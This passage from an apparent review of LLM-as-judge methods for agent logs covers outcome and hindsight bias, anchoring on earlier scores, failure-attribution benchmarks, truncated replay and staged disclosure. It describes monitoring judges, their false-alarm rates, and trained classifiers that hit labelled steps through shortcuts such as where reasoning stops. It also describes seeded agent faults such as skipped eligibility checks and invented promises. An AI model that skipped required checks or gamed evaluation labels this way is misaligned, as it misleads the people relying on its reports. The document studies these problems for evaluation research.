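Some deference would be reasonable, because the judges had no warning that the expert might be fictitious. Suppose a judge knows that it is right 76% of the time and believes that the expert is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the judge has only about a 26% chance of being right, so it should usually switch. This reasoning doesn't apply when the judge has just counted the 200 records, because its evidence is then much stronger than its average accuracy suggests.

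A claim of failure usually overturned more correct verdicts than a claim of success did. On web research tasks, for example, the rates were 53% and 14%. Only SWE-bench Verified showed the reverse. If step ratings followed the same pattern, a failed ending would lower them more than a successful ending would raise them, which is why the prefix-only group matters.

A second experiment by Brown and colleagues was closer to log review. Sonnet read failed runs and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. When told that an expert had found all the listed kinds, Sonnet marked 65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked. When asked to verify them instead, it marked 22%.

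The effect also depended on who made the claim and where it appeared. With another wording, the effect was 80% when the claim was attributed to a domain expert, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier model judge. The strongest claim had an effect of 77% in the judge's instructions and 43% when the researchers put it in the log as one of the agent's turns. Outcome labels in agent logs usually come from automated graders, so the results for a human expert may overstate the labels' influence. These runs had no correct list of errors, so the percentages measure how much the judge's assessments changed, not how many mistakes it made.

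An agent that can test its own work sometimes recovers from false results. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 24 debugging tasks, each with twelve candidate patches and a history of four earlier attempts with their test scores. When the researchers swapped the scores between patches, Astra's first choice changed in 60% of comparisons. After Astra had applied patches and seen fresh results, its final choice differed in 17%. Its average score on hidden tests still fell from 1.000 to 0.875. The final choices did not change when the researchers reordered the history but kept each patch with its own score, so the loss came from the mismatched scores, not the new order.

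Astra recovered less well when it planned machine-learning experiments. It started with eight recorded trials and could run three new ones before submitting a final design. With swapped scores, the average quality of its submissions fell from 0.618 to 0.359 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its planning then did worse than a random search, which reached 0.443 when it also started from swapped scores.

Astra did not show outcome bias in either experiment. An agent choosing its next action should normally use earlier results, and Astra had no reason to doubt them. Using the outcome would be a mistake only if Astra were rating how sensible an earlier choice had been.

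Xu and colleagues do provide a control that matched endings would need, because a model can answer differently when it reads the same text twice. In several of their experiments they made two calls in each condition and calculated

effect = disagreement between conditions − average disagreement within a condition.

Suppose a judge changes its verdict on step 4 in 10% of repeated readings of the same log and in 25% of comparisons between the two endings. The ending then accounts for 15 percentage points. Without the repeated readings, a researcher would attribute all 25 points to outcome bias.

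### Scores and labels without evidence

A bare label gives the judge a result but no later observations to check it against. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with scores. Eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

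Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

The effect was smallest for code review, at 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. This may be encouraging for logs of coding agents, although only five texts involved code review. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the same prompt also added an attempt number and described the text as a revision. It also doesn't show what effect a high earlier score would have.

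It is unclear whether a very low earlier score lowers a judge's rating more than a near miss does. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average rating dropped from 5.00 to about 4.36, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, the same model's rating rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. A reviewer's tool that displays partial scores could therefore affect ratings differently from one that displays only "failed".

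Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used a fuller set of labels. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries. The labels identified each summary's writer as a language model or an older extraction program, and did not concern success or failure. Depending on the condition, the prompt gave no labels, supposedly true labels, the same labels reversed, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. In the final condition, the judge saw reversed labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the true ones.

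In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win, and the "true" labels could not have been accurate for both. When the judges gave a direct verdict, all the measured movement under these labels was towards the summary the label favoured. For three of the five models, the same was true of the meaningless badge.

These figures measure the share of all movement that went in the label's direction, not how often verdicts changed, so a judge that changed one verdict in a thousand could still score 100%. Reversing the labels produced almost no movement towards the newly favoured summary, although a judge that followed the labels' content should have reversed its preference. This suggests that the presence of labels affected the judges, but it doesn't establish that the judges followed their content. Tapwal and colleagues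 report no confidence intervals.

The last condition gives a clearer sign of instability. When the true labels replaced the reversed ones, the judges that gave direct verdicts changed their decision in 76% to 85% of cases. Answering a second time may by itself have caused some of these changes.

### Warnings, reasoning and locked notes

Warnings worked better against false verdicts than the human research on hindsight would suggest, but not reliably. When Brown and colleagues told Sonnet that any earlier review might be wrong and that it should reach its own conclusion, it gave up 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. But it also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts in response to the expert's claim, 12% instead of 30%. Requiring Sonnet to cite evidence for every requirement helped much less, reducing the share of correct verdicts it gave up from 18% to 16%.

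Kapetanovic and colleagues found that warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier judgments helped on one task but not on another. When the model scored a single summary, earlier scores shifted its score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking it to reason through each criterion increased the shift to 0.63. In the other task, the model classified 219 commercial messages by whether they complied with a campaign's rules. Seeing a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label. Developers would need to test a warning on their own judge and task before relying on it.

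In the strongest procedure in the study by Tapwal and colleagues, the judge writes notes with supporting quotations, cannot change them afterwards, and scores from the notes alone. Under this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the true labels appeared. However, the judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, and a judge that considers two summaries equal has little reason to change its verdict when their labels change. A tie was the right answer for paraphrases, but a judge reading a log has to give each step a definite rating. The judge also sees the labels while writing its notes, whereas staged disclosure withholds the result until the first rating is recorded.

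Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should teach judges to weigh earlier verdicts properly rather than simply hide them, because the verdicts sometimes correct mistakes. That makes sense when the judge is deciding whether the run succeeded. The same argument is much weaker when the judge is assessing the quality of decisions, because even a correct result is little evidence of whether one step was reasonable. That judge would lose few useful corrections if the result were hidden.

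### Estimating an outcome before and after learning it

Early tests of hindsight bias in language models were part of broad surveys. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, with 30,000 pairs of prompts about management decisions. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models. The models are now more than two years old, and a typical pair of prompts involved a choice about something like a marketing budget, so the study offers little guidance on how a current judge would read a long log.

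A later experiment by Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, has a structure much closer to matched endings. It uses 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate calls, a model estimates the probability of an outcome in advance, or learns that the outcome happened and tries to reconstruct what it would have predicted. Let F be the advance estimate and R the reconstruction after an instruction to set the outcome aside. For outcomes O₁ and O₂, the average shift is

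shift = ½ × {[R(O₁) − F(O₁)] + [R(O₂) − F(O₂)]}.

A positive shift means that the model gives each outcome a higher probability after reading that the outcome occurred. Because each situation appears with both outcomes, the shift doesn't depend on one of them being more plausible. Another condition omits the instruction to set the outcome aside, to measure the instruction's effect. For an agent log, O₁ and O₂ could be success and failure from the same prefix.

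Jhang also asks models for the probability of an outcome that the prompt has already reported as fact, so the answer should be close to 100%. Across all five biases in the study, 11 of 45 planned tests confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, an increase in gpt-oss-120b's error on the known-outcome question. The model failed to use the outcome when it was relevant, which is almost the reverse of hindsight bias. A matched-endings test should include a similar check, such as asking whether the run succeeded, because a judge that overlooked the ending would appear unbiased.

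Jhang cites one study that used material more like a log. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. As in an agent's run, early events in a patient's timeline change meaning once the reader knows the later ones.

### From verdicts and everyday questions to steps

In these experiments, the false verdicts and earlier scores answered the same question the judge was asked. If the prompt contains "an expert found that this run failed" and the question is whether the run failed, the judge can copy the answer. But knowing that the run failed doesn't directly tell the judge whether the edit at step 4 was reasonable. A model could therefore defer heavily to verdicts and still rate steps fairly, or resist false verdicts and still mark down every step of a run that really failed.

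Step ratings also give the judge more freedom. A test can show whether a database contains 200 new records, but not whether a careful engineer would have checked the settings file before editing the parser. Brown and colleagues suggest that verdicts may be easier to shift where the evidence is less decisive, though they didn't measure this directly. If they are right, an outcome could affect a step rating more than it affects a verdict.

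Later observations may strengthen the effect by explaining the failure. A label alone gives no reason for the failure, while a full log shows exactly how the separator change broke another test, and people show more hindsight bias when they have a clear causal story. But the same observations can show that the failure had nothing to do with step 4, which should protect a careful judge. Both the whole-log and label-only groups are necessary because later observations could either strengthen or weaken the effect.

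Another weakness of everyday and general-knowledge questions is that the answers may be in a model's training data. The situations Jhang used come from a public collection, so even an advance estimate may not be a real prediction. Public coding tasks have the same problem. A judge trained on the correct fix may rate the agent against that fix before reading any ending, so its prefix-only ratings could already contain hindsight. New or private tasks would give a cleaner baseline.

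The number of different prefixes matters more than the number of ratings. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 192,000 calls, but they treat the 20 texts as the limit on how far their results generalise. Likewise, a thousand ratings of the parser edit would give a precise estimate for that edit only. A claim about outcome bias in log review would need many steps from many tasks, including reasonable steps in failed runs and poor ones in successful runs.

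## Looking for the faulty step when the result is known

A developer with a failed run usually starts from the failure and works backwards to the step that caused it. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they often give it to model judges because the logs are long. To name the faulty step, a judge has to decide that it was a mistake (decision quality) and that it led to the failure (realised contribution). The outcome is proper evidence of whether the step led to the failure, but knowing it can bias the judge's view of whether the step was a mistake.

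### Three definitions of the faulty step

The usual definition comes from Who&When, a dataset of failed runs that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state it formally. Keep everything before step t, replace the action at step t with a feasible corrective one, and let the run continue. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error, and the root cause is the earliest such step:

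t* = min { t : correcting the action at step t makes the run succeed }.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. The paper places the fault with the second agent, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

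LongRCA, a dataset of longer runs, uses a third definition of the root cause. As Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) summarise it in *CoLFA*, the root cause is the earliest step that introduces an error leading to the failure, provided that no later step corrects it.

These definitions identify different steps in the failed test repair. The agent made the error at step 10, when it changed the separator for the whole project. But failure became inevitable only at step 12, because until then the agent could still have run the full test suite and undone the change before submitting.

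A run with two fatal errors is harder to judge. Suppose an agent with a fixed budget books a non-refundable flight for the wrong day, then a non-refundable hotel room in the wrong town. If one booking is corrected and the agent still gets the other wrong, the run fails, so neither error meets the first definition. Jin and colleagues call the root cause unique by definition, which holds only if at least one decisive error exists. Under the other two definitions, the flight is the faulty step, and the equally serious hotel mistake gets no blame.

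In the run that ended because a usually reliable server failed to deliver a file, the agent did nothing wrong. Under the second definition, the faulty step is the file request, because failure became inevitable there. Under the first definition, taken literally, step 1 is the earliest decisive error, because if someone re-ran the task from there after a harmless change, the server would probably respond and the run would succeed. The word "corrective" rules this out only if someone has already decided that the original action was wrong, and the definition gives no way to decide that.

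| Definition | Failed test repair | Two fatal bookings | Failed server request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest error whose correction brings success | Step 10 | None, if the agent repeats the other error | None, if the action must have been wrong; otherwise possibly step 1 |
| Earliest point at which failure is inevitable | Step 12 | The flight | The request |
| Earliest error that leads to failure and stays uncorrected | Step 10 | The flight | None |

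For the server request, the right answer is that no step was at fault, but a judge often can't give that answer. The prompts in *CoLFA* tell the judge to choose the erroneous step from a list that has no option for "none". When a run fails by chance, a judge prompted this way has to blame a reasonable step, and a developer who acts on that judgment may change a decision that was right.

### Who&When and its three procedures

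Who&When contains 184 failed logs from systems in which several agents share the work. 126 of the logs, averaging 8.7 steps, come from teams that software assembled for each task. The other 58, averaging 51.6 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which one agent directs the rest. For each log, expert annotators recorded the agent responsible for the failure and the earliest decisive error.

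Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to model judges in three ways. In the whole-log procedure, the judge reads the entire log and names the step where the decisive error occurred. In the step-by-step procedure, it reads from the beginning, says after each step whether the error has occurred, and stops when it answers yes. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

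They ran each procedure with and without giving the judge the reference answer, which is the correct answer to the agent's original task. The reference answer gives the judge information that the agent lacked, so hiding the later steps of the log does not put the judge in the agent's position. For example, if the correct answer is 1912 and the agent opens a page that gives 1921, a judge with the reference answer can immediately identify the page as misleading.

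Chen and colleagues used TraceElephant, their own set of 220 failed logs, to measure the effect of the reference answer. The table shows the percentage of logs for which the judge named exactly the labelled step.

| Procedure | With reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 28.1 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 12.9 | 9.1 |

The reference answer added about four or five points, so it helps judges find the step the annotators chose. The test does not show whether the judges also became harsher on reasonable steps.

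### Where results stand in 2026

Current models still have difficulty identifying the exact faulty step. Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Luna with *ReCast*, a trained system that scores steps using a language model's internal activations as the model reads the log. The figures are again percentages of logs in which the system named the exact labelled step.

| Dataset | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | *ReCast* |
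|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled teams | 16 | 27 | 32 | 45 |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 6 | 18 | 19 | 33 |
| TraceElephant, assembled teams | 13 | 15 | 29 | 36 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| AFTraj-2K | 11 | 19 | 54 | 84 |
| Who&When Pro | 26 | 33 | 64 | 91 |

Luo and colleagues report similar limits. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, their method finds the labelled step in 46.2% of the Who&When logs. On LongRCA, where logs average 156 steps, its best result is 23.6%.

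In every row, GPT-5.6 Luna did better when judging step by step than when given the whole log, but Chen and colleagues found the reverse on their logs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding later steps, so it can't establish whether knowing the ending hurt Luna's judgments. A step-by-step judge also answers many short questions instead of one long one, and it stops at the first error, which suits labels that mark the earliest error. The step-by-step procedure also uses far more tokens. In tests by Luo and colleagues with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it used about 111,000 per Who&When log, compared with 8,400 for the whole-log procedure.

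### Finding the label without diagnosing the error

The high scores in the last two rows of the table need particular care. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether a judge has to diagnose an error to score well on such datasets. In Who&When Pro, researchers caused each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. The altered step is labelled as the faulty one.

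Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. It read each step alone, without the task or the rest of the log, so it could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. It still picked the labelled step in all 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that works in ALFWorld, and in 95.2% of 3,276 logs from another agent system, smolagents. GPT-4.1 read the complete ALFAgent logs and picked the labelled step in 58.8% of them.

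The altered step in the ALFAgent logs can also be found without reading what the agent wrote. In 310 of the 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the altered step, so choosing the last step with reasoning is almost always right.

Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels learned to rely on this pattern. They scored between 99.7% and 100% on logs they had not seen in training. Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error with ordinary sentences about the task, leaving the error unchanged. The smaller model's accuracy fell to about 2% in one training run and below 1% in another, and the larger model's fell to between 64% and 69%. GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on the labels, lost only 4.2 points.

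This casts some doubt on *ReCast*'s scores of 84% and 91%, because Jin and colleagues trained it on other logs from the same two datasets. On Who&When and TraceElephant, for which they used separate training data, it scored between 27% and 45%. Xu and Gao did not test *ReCast*, so how much it relies on such patterns is unknown. They also could not tell whether their classifier recognised traces of the added instruction or steps where the mistake was stated plainly. In 46 ALFAgent logs, for instance, the reasoning at the labelled step begins with "Repetitive loop". But the classifier still reached 98.4% after they deleted such recurring phrases and retrained it.

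### Judges that read only the steps so far

AFTraj, which mixes deliberately caused failures with natural ones, better shows what a judge can find before a run ends. After each new step, the judge sees the log so far and either calls it safe or names the step that contains the error. Only the first step it names counts. Xu and Gao report these percentages for 163 failures.

| Judge | Caused failures (108) | Natural failures (55) | All |
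|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0 | 58.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.9 | 50.9 | 35.0 |
| Word classifier, current step only | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |

The word classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall only because of the mix of caused and natural failures. It does well on the caused failures and badly on the natural ones. Always choosing the fourth step would be right 25.8% of the time.

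On the natural failures, the four language models named the labelled step in 51% to 58% of cases without seeing how the run ended. At least some labelled errors can therefore be recognised before the run ends, and a judge that blames such a step isn't necessarily relying on hindsight. However, the judges may still use steps that come after the error. For example, a judge that first reports an error at step 7 may name step 5, having used steps 6 and 7 to recognise it. The test set also includes 169 runs without errors, but these don't count towards accuracy, so the figures don't show how often the judges blame sound steps.

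Judges that read the whole log tend to name a step that is too late. Of GPT-4.1's 128 wrong answers on the ALFAgent logs, 87 came after the labelled error, as did 105 of Claude Sonnet 5's 133, by a median of eight steps. The judges may be choosing the step where the trouble becomes visible. But when an error occurs early in a run, most random wrong guesses would also come after it.

### When experts name different steps

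All these scores treat one label as correct, so a judge that names another defensible step is marked wrong. Before discussing uncertain cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some disagreement comes from missing information. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because those logs include what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. On their own logs, removing such inputs and the description of the system cut one method's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30% to 17%. The same gap would undermine any rating of decision quality, because a judge needs to see what an agent received to tell what it knew.

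Better logs would not settle every case, because people can read the same log and hold different standards for a good decision. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently review 289 logs of failed runs. The experts could mark any number of steps as contributing to the failure, and for each one they explained the problem and what the agent should have done. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one illustration, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they start writing code, while another considers that strategy acceptable and blames a later step.

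In and colleagues keep all the answers and rank steps by how many experts marked them. This is more informative than a single label, and it doesn't force the experts to agree on one step. When all three experts marked a step, In and colleagues treat it as the most certain kind of failure and the first to fix. But all three had read the complete log of a failed run, so hindsight may have biased them in the same way. In the study of insurance claims, reviewers agreed more about the quality of care when the injury was permanent, perhaps because a severe outcome led both to find fault. Unanimity would be better evidence of a bad decision if at least one expert had judged the step from the prefix alone.

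In and colleagues also found that models, when sampled several times, produce many of the experts' different answers. They conclude that earlier poor results came mainly from requiring a single label. This is probably part of the reason, but accepting more answers and allowing more attempts both make a match easier, even for a judge that guesses.

### Using the outcome only for the search

*CoLFA* tries to separate legitimate use of the outcome from biased use. It starts from the final result and traces backwards, linking steps where one agent handed work to another or where the same number, identifier or quoted text reappears. The judge then reads these steps in detail, along with a short overview of the whole run. On LongRCA's multi-agent logs, this selection keeps about half of the agents' steps on average. It includes the step labelled as faulty in 78.9% of logs, and in the rest the judge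 cannot answer correctly.

The outcome guides this search, but the prompt tells the judge to assess each action against "the information available at that step". Later events should count only when the judge decides whether a mistake mattered to the failure. In the test repair, the judge would trace the broken test back to the separator change at step 10, then ask whether the agent had seen anything by then to suggest that other files relied on commas. If it hadn't, step 10 caused the failure but was a reasonable decision, and the judge should not call it a mistake.

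This division of labour is sensible, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether the judge follows it. They removed the step selection, the organisation of the text, or both, and kept the instructions the same. With both removed, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read every agent step in full and found the labelled step in 37.0% of the Who&When logs, compared with 44.6% for the complete method. The same model scored only 17.4% with the original whole-log procedure. *CoLFA*'s instructions may explain much of the difference between 17.4% and 37.0%. However, they also define the target more precisely and require the judge to separate an error from its later effects, so the contribution of the sentence about available information is unknown.

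Accuracy against the labels would be a poor test of that sentence anyway, because a judge could name the labelled step every time and still exaggerate how obvious the mistake had been. A better test would have judges rate reasonable steps under matched endings, with and without the sentence in an otherwise identical prompt. Instructions to disregard an outcome have had little effect on people and mixed effects on models, so it is unsafe to assume this one works.

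### Good results that hide bad steps

Failure attribution leaves out successful runs. Under the definition Jin and colleagues use, a successful run has no root cause, however careless its steps. For example, an agent that issues refunds without checking whether customers are eligible will often pay the right person the right amount, and failure attribution would then miss the skipped check.

*trajectory-judge* tests whether model judges notice such steps. It simulates a customer-support desk with a written procedure. A script first produces a correct run. The software then makes one edit at a known step, such as removing the eligibility check, and replays the run so that the later observations come from the environment. The resulting dataset has 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones. In 175 of the faulty runs, the customer still receives the right refund or referral, and in the other 125 the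 result is wrong.

Because each faulty run has a clean original, the study can separate detection from general suspicion:

paired difference = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

| Judge | Faults with a good result | Faults with a bad result | False alarms on clean runs | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reads only the request and reply | 45% | 84% | 33% | 0.16 |
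| Qwen2.5 14B, reads and checks every step | 77% | 98% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reads and checks every step | 98% | 100% | 100% | −0.01 |

The first judge flagged almost half of the faults behind good results, but that rate overstates how many it detected. Four of the six types of fault leave the reply unchanged, so the judge sees exactly the same text as in the clean run. It flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the type, and flagged the clean originals just as often. The smallest model flagged every clean run, so it would look like the best of the three on a dataset that contained only faulty runs.

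When Qwen2.5 14B read the steps and was told to check each one, it caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired difference on these faults was 0.69 instead of 1.00. It was much weaker at catching promises that the agent invented in its reply. When told to check each step, it flagged one of the four invented promises in every run, but it flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

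This judge flagged the skipped eligibility check every time, whether the result was good or bad. Skipping the check did no harm when the customer was due a full refund, but the agent refunded too much when a restocking fee applied. The written procedure required the check, so the judge had only to notice that it was missing. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the judge spots steps that break no rule but are still unwise, such as the repeated test runs in the successful test repair. To spot those, the judge has to decide what a competent agent would have done.

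There were no false alarms, but with only 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If one run in twenty contained a fault, a judge with a 3.6% false-alarm rate would be right only about 55% of the time when it reported a fault.

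## Hiding everything after the judged step

Judges who look for the step that caused a failure know that the run failed, and most can read how it ended. Truncated replay hides both facts by showing the judge only the log up to the judged step. The ending then cannot cause the judge's mistakes unless the judge can infer it from that part of the log. The judge also loses any useful information in the later steps. Truncated replay therefore suits questions about decision quality and success probability, but not realised contribution, which depends on those later steps.

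### Running a truncated replay

The procedure for a set of logs is as follows.

1. Choose the question, because it determines whether the prefix ends at the agent's action (for decision quality) or includes the observation that the action returned (for success probability).
2. Choose the checkpoints, meaning the steps to judge, before looking at any outcome. Steps 4 and 8 of every run would do for the test repair.
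3. Cut each log at its checkpoint and remove everything else that carries the outcome, such as the score, the total length of the run or a folder name like "failed".
4. Show each prefix to the judge in a fresh session and in random order, so that a longer prefix of the same run cannot inform the judgement of a shorter one.
5. Record the score, the judge's confidence and a short reason.
6. Match the scores with the outcomes only when all the scores are in.

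The final comparison tests estimates of success probability. If the judge is calibrated, about 60% of the prefixes it scores at 0.6 come from runs that succeed. The comparison can't test ratings of decision quality in the same way, because a reasonable step may well come before a failure.

Using a fresh session for each step requires more reading than going through the log once. A judge who scores all 12 steps of the test repair separately reads 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 steps of log instead of 12. For a 50-step run the total is 1,275, or 275 if the judge scores only every fifth step.

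### How a prefix can give away the ending

A shortened log can still reveal the run's total length, which is easy to overlook. If researchers cut every log a quarter of the way through, a 12-step run yields a 3-step prefix and a 48-step run yields a 12-step one. If failed runs tend to be longer, a longer prefix suggests failure, a clue nobody had while the agent was working.

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published failure predictor and measured this leak on it. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The predictor scored 0.630 when it read the first 25% of each run, but 0.566 when it read about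 as much log cut at a fixed number of turns (rounds of the agent's loop, roughly steps). The run's final length alone, without any of the log, scored 0.614, so most of the advantage of the percentage cut probably came from length. The remedy is an absolute-turn checkpoint, for example after the fifth turn of every run, regardless of the run's final length.

A counter that reads "step 7 of 12" can also reveal what happened after the judged step. If the agent had a budget of 50 steps, the judge learns from the counter that the agent chose to stop at step 12, which agents often do when they think they have finished. But if the budget was 12 steps, the judge should see that number, because the agent knew it too and could plan around it. The counter should therefore show the budget and hide the actual length.

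Absolute checkpoints have a different problem, because short runs end before the later checkpoints. One dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used has about 80,000 coding runs, of which 79,929 lasted at least two turns but only 35,554 lasted at least twenty. A judge may do better at turn 20 than at turn 2 because the longer prefix gives it more information, or because the remaining runs are easier to judge.

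The researchers separated these explanations by scoring the same 63,657 runs, all of which lasted at least ten turns, at every early checkpoint. AUROC among runs of the same task still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the longer prefixes did contain more information. Results from this fixed cohort don't predict how well a live monitor will do, however, because after one turn no one can tell which runs will last for ten.

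Text written later can also end up in an early prefix. Some harnesses shorten a long history by replacing old observations with a summary. In a log saved at the end of the test repair, step 3 might then be replaced by a sentence the model wrote after step 9, when it already knew about the separator. To avoid this, the researcher has to rebuild, from the original messages, what the model received at each step. If the judge can open files, it also needs the repository as it stood at that step, not the repaired version.

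The choice of where to cut may depend on hindsight. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a set of agent logs with safety errors, cuts each unsafe run just after its first risky action and the safe runs at random points. A judge who knew this rule, or learned it from examples, would only need to check the last action. A safer design applies one rule to every run, with some cuts before the error, some at it and some after it. If each faulty run has a clean original, as in *trajectory-judge*, the researcher can cut both at the same step.

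Cutting the log doesn't remove what the judge already knows, such as a fix that appeared in a model's training data or another run of the same task that a person reviewed that morning. Researchers can test a model by giving it only the task description and asking for the fix. If its answer names the separator, hindsight may still affect its judgment of step 4, even though the log shows nothing after that step. A human reviewer can avoid the problem by judging only one run of each task.

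No checklist will catch every leak. Another easy check is to remove the log's text and try to predict the outcome from everything else the judge would see, such as layout, counters and file names. Predictions better than chance among runs of the same task would suggest a leak.

### Recording a judgement before showing the rest

Staged disclosure begins like truncated replay but later gives the judge the missing evidence. The judge reads the prefix and records a rating, a confidence level and a reason, which the software then locks. The judge then sees the step's observation, the later steps and finally the outcome label, and may add a new rating after each without deleting the old ones.

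The reasons make the later ratings easier to interpret. Suppose a judge rates the decision quality of the parser edit at 7 out of 10, then lowers it to 6 after reading step 9. If she lowered it because she had overlooked that the data file at step 3 was full of semicolons, she is correcting her reading of the prefix. If she lowered it because the separator turned out to be wrong, she has used something the agent couldn't know, and the researcher should keep the 7.

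The design comes from forensic science. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter about DNA evidence, warns that people tend to interpret data in line with their expectations, most of all when the data are ambiguous and the examiner knows case facts irrelevant to the test. Under sequential unmasking, the examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. In a later version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also state how confident they are and are restricted in what they may change after seeing the profile.

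An examiner needs the suspect's profile to declare a match, but seeing it can still cause bias. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes the danger as circular reasoning, in which the examiner starts from the suspect and looks in the evidence for features that fit. According to that paper, the FBI's laboratory gave more weight to a linear approach partly because of an inquiry into its mistaken match of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Similarly, the outcome of a run helps a judge find out what a step contributed, but a judge who starts from the outcome may search the early steps for signs of what happened later.

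When there are several pieces of evidence, *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For instance, a pathologist should examine the body before hearing anything else about the case. With an agent's log, a judge following this order would read the commands and their outputs first, then the agent's account of what it had achieved, and finally the score.

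The evidence that outside information biases judgements is stronger than the evidence that the remedy works. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners judged prints they had judged before. When researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. This is a good reason to lock the first record, but it doesn't show that doing so makes the final conclusion more accurate.

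Some forensic scientists argue that background information makes examiners more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* responds with a mathematical model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence. In the model, a small drop in the examiner's standard can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The model shows what would follow if context lowered an examiner's standards, but it isn't a trial of unmasking.

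Under staged disclosure, the first rating can't depend on anything the judge hasn't yet seen, and no trial is needed to show this. Each judge also has a record of her first rating to check against, which the informed students in Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment lacked. It is less certain how far the later ratings can be trusted. A judge who first gave a 7 may defend it against good evidence, so her second rating could move too little. The difference between her two ratings also mixes bias with proper learning. Comparing second ratings under matched endings would help separate the two.

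### Failure prediction within a single task

Researchers usually measure how well a prefix predicts the outcome by collecting runs of many tasks, using a predictor to assign a risk score early in each run, and calculating one AUROC across all the runs. This pooled score can be high even if the predictor has learned nothing from the runs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Django, a public web framework, which one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. Consider a predictor that never opens a log and gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9. There are ten failed and ten successful runs, which makes 100 pairs of one failure and one success:

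- In 81 pairs the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18 pairs both runs come from the same task, so the scores tie and count as 9.
- In one pair the failure comes from the easy task and the success from the hard one, so the ranking is wrong.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, but within either task it is exactly 0.5. The predictor's scores reflect only which task is harder, so they can't be used to tell which attempts at a given task will fail.

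In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both runs belong to the same task, then

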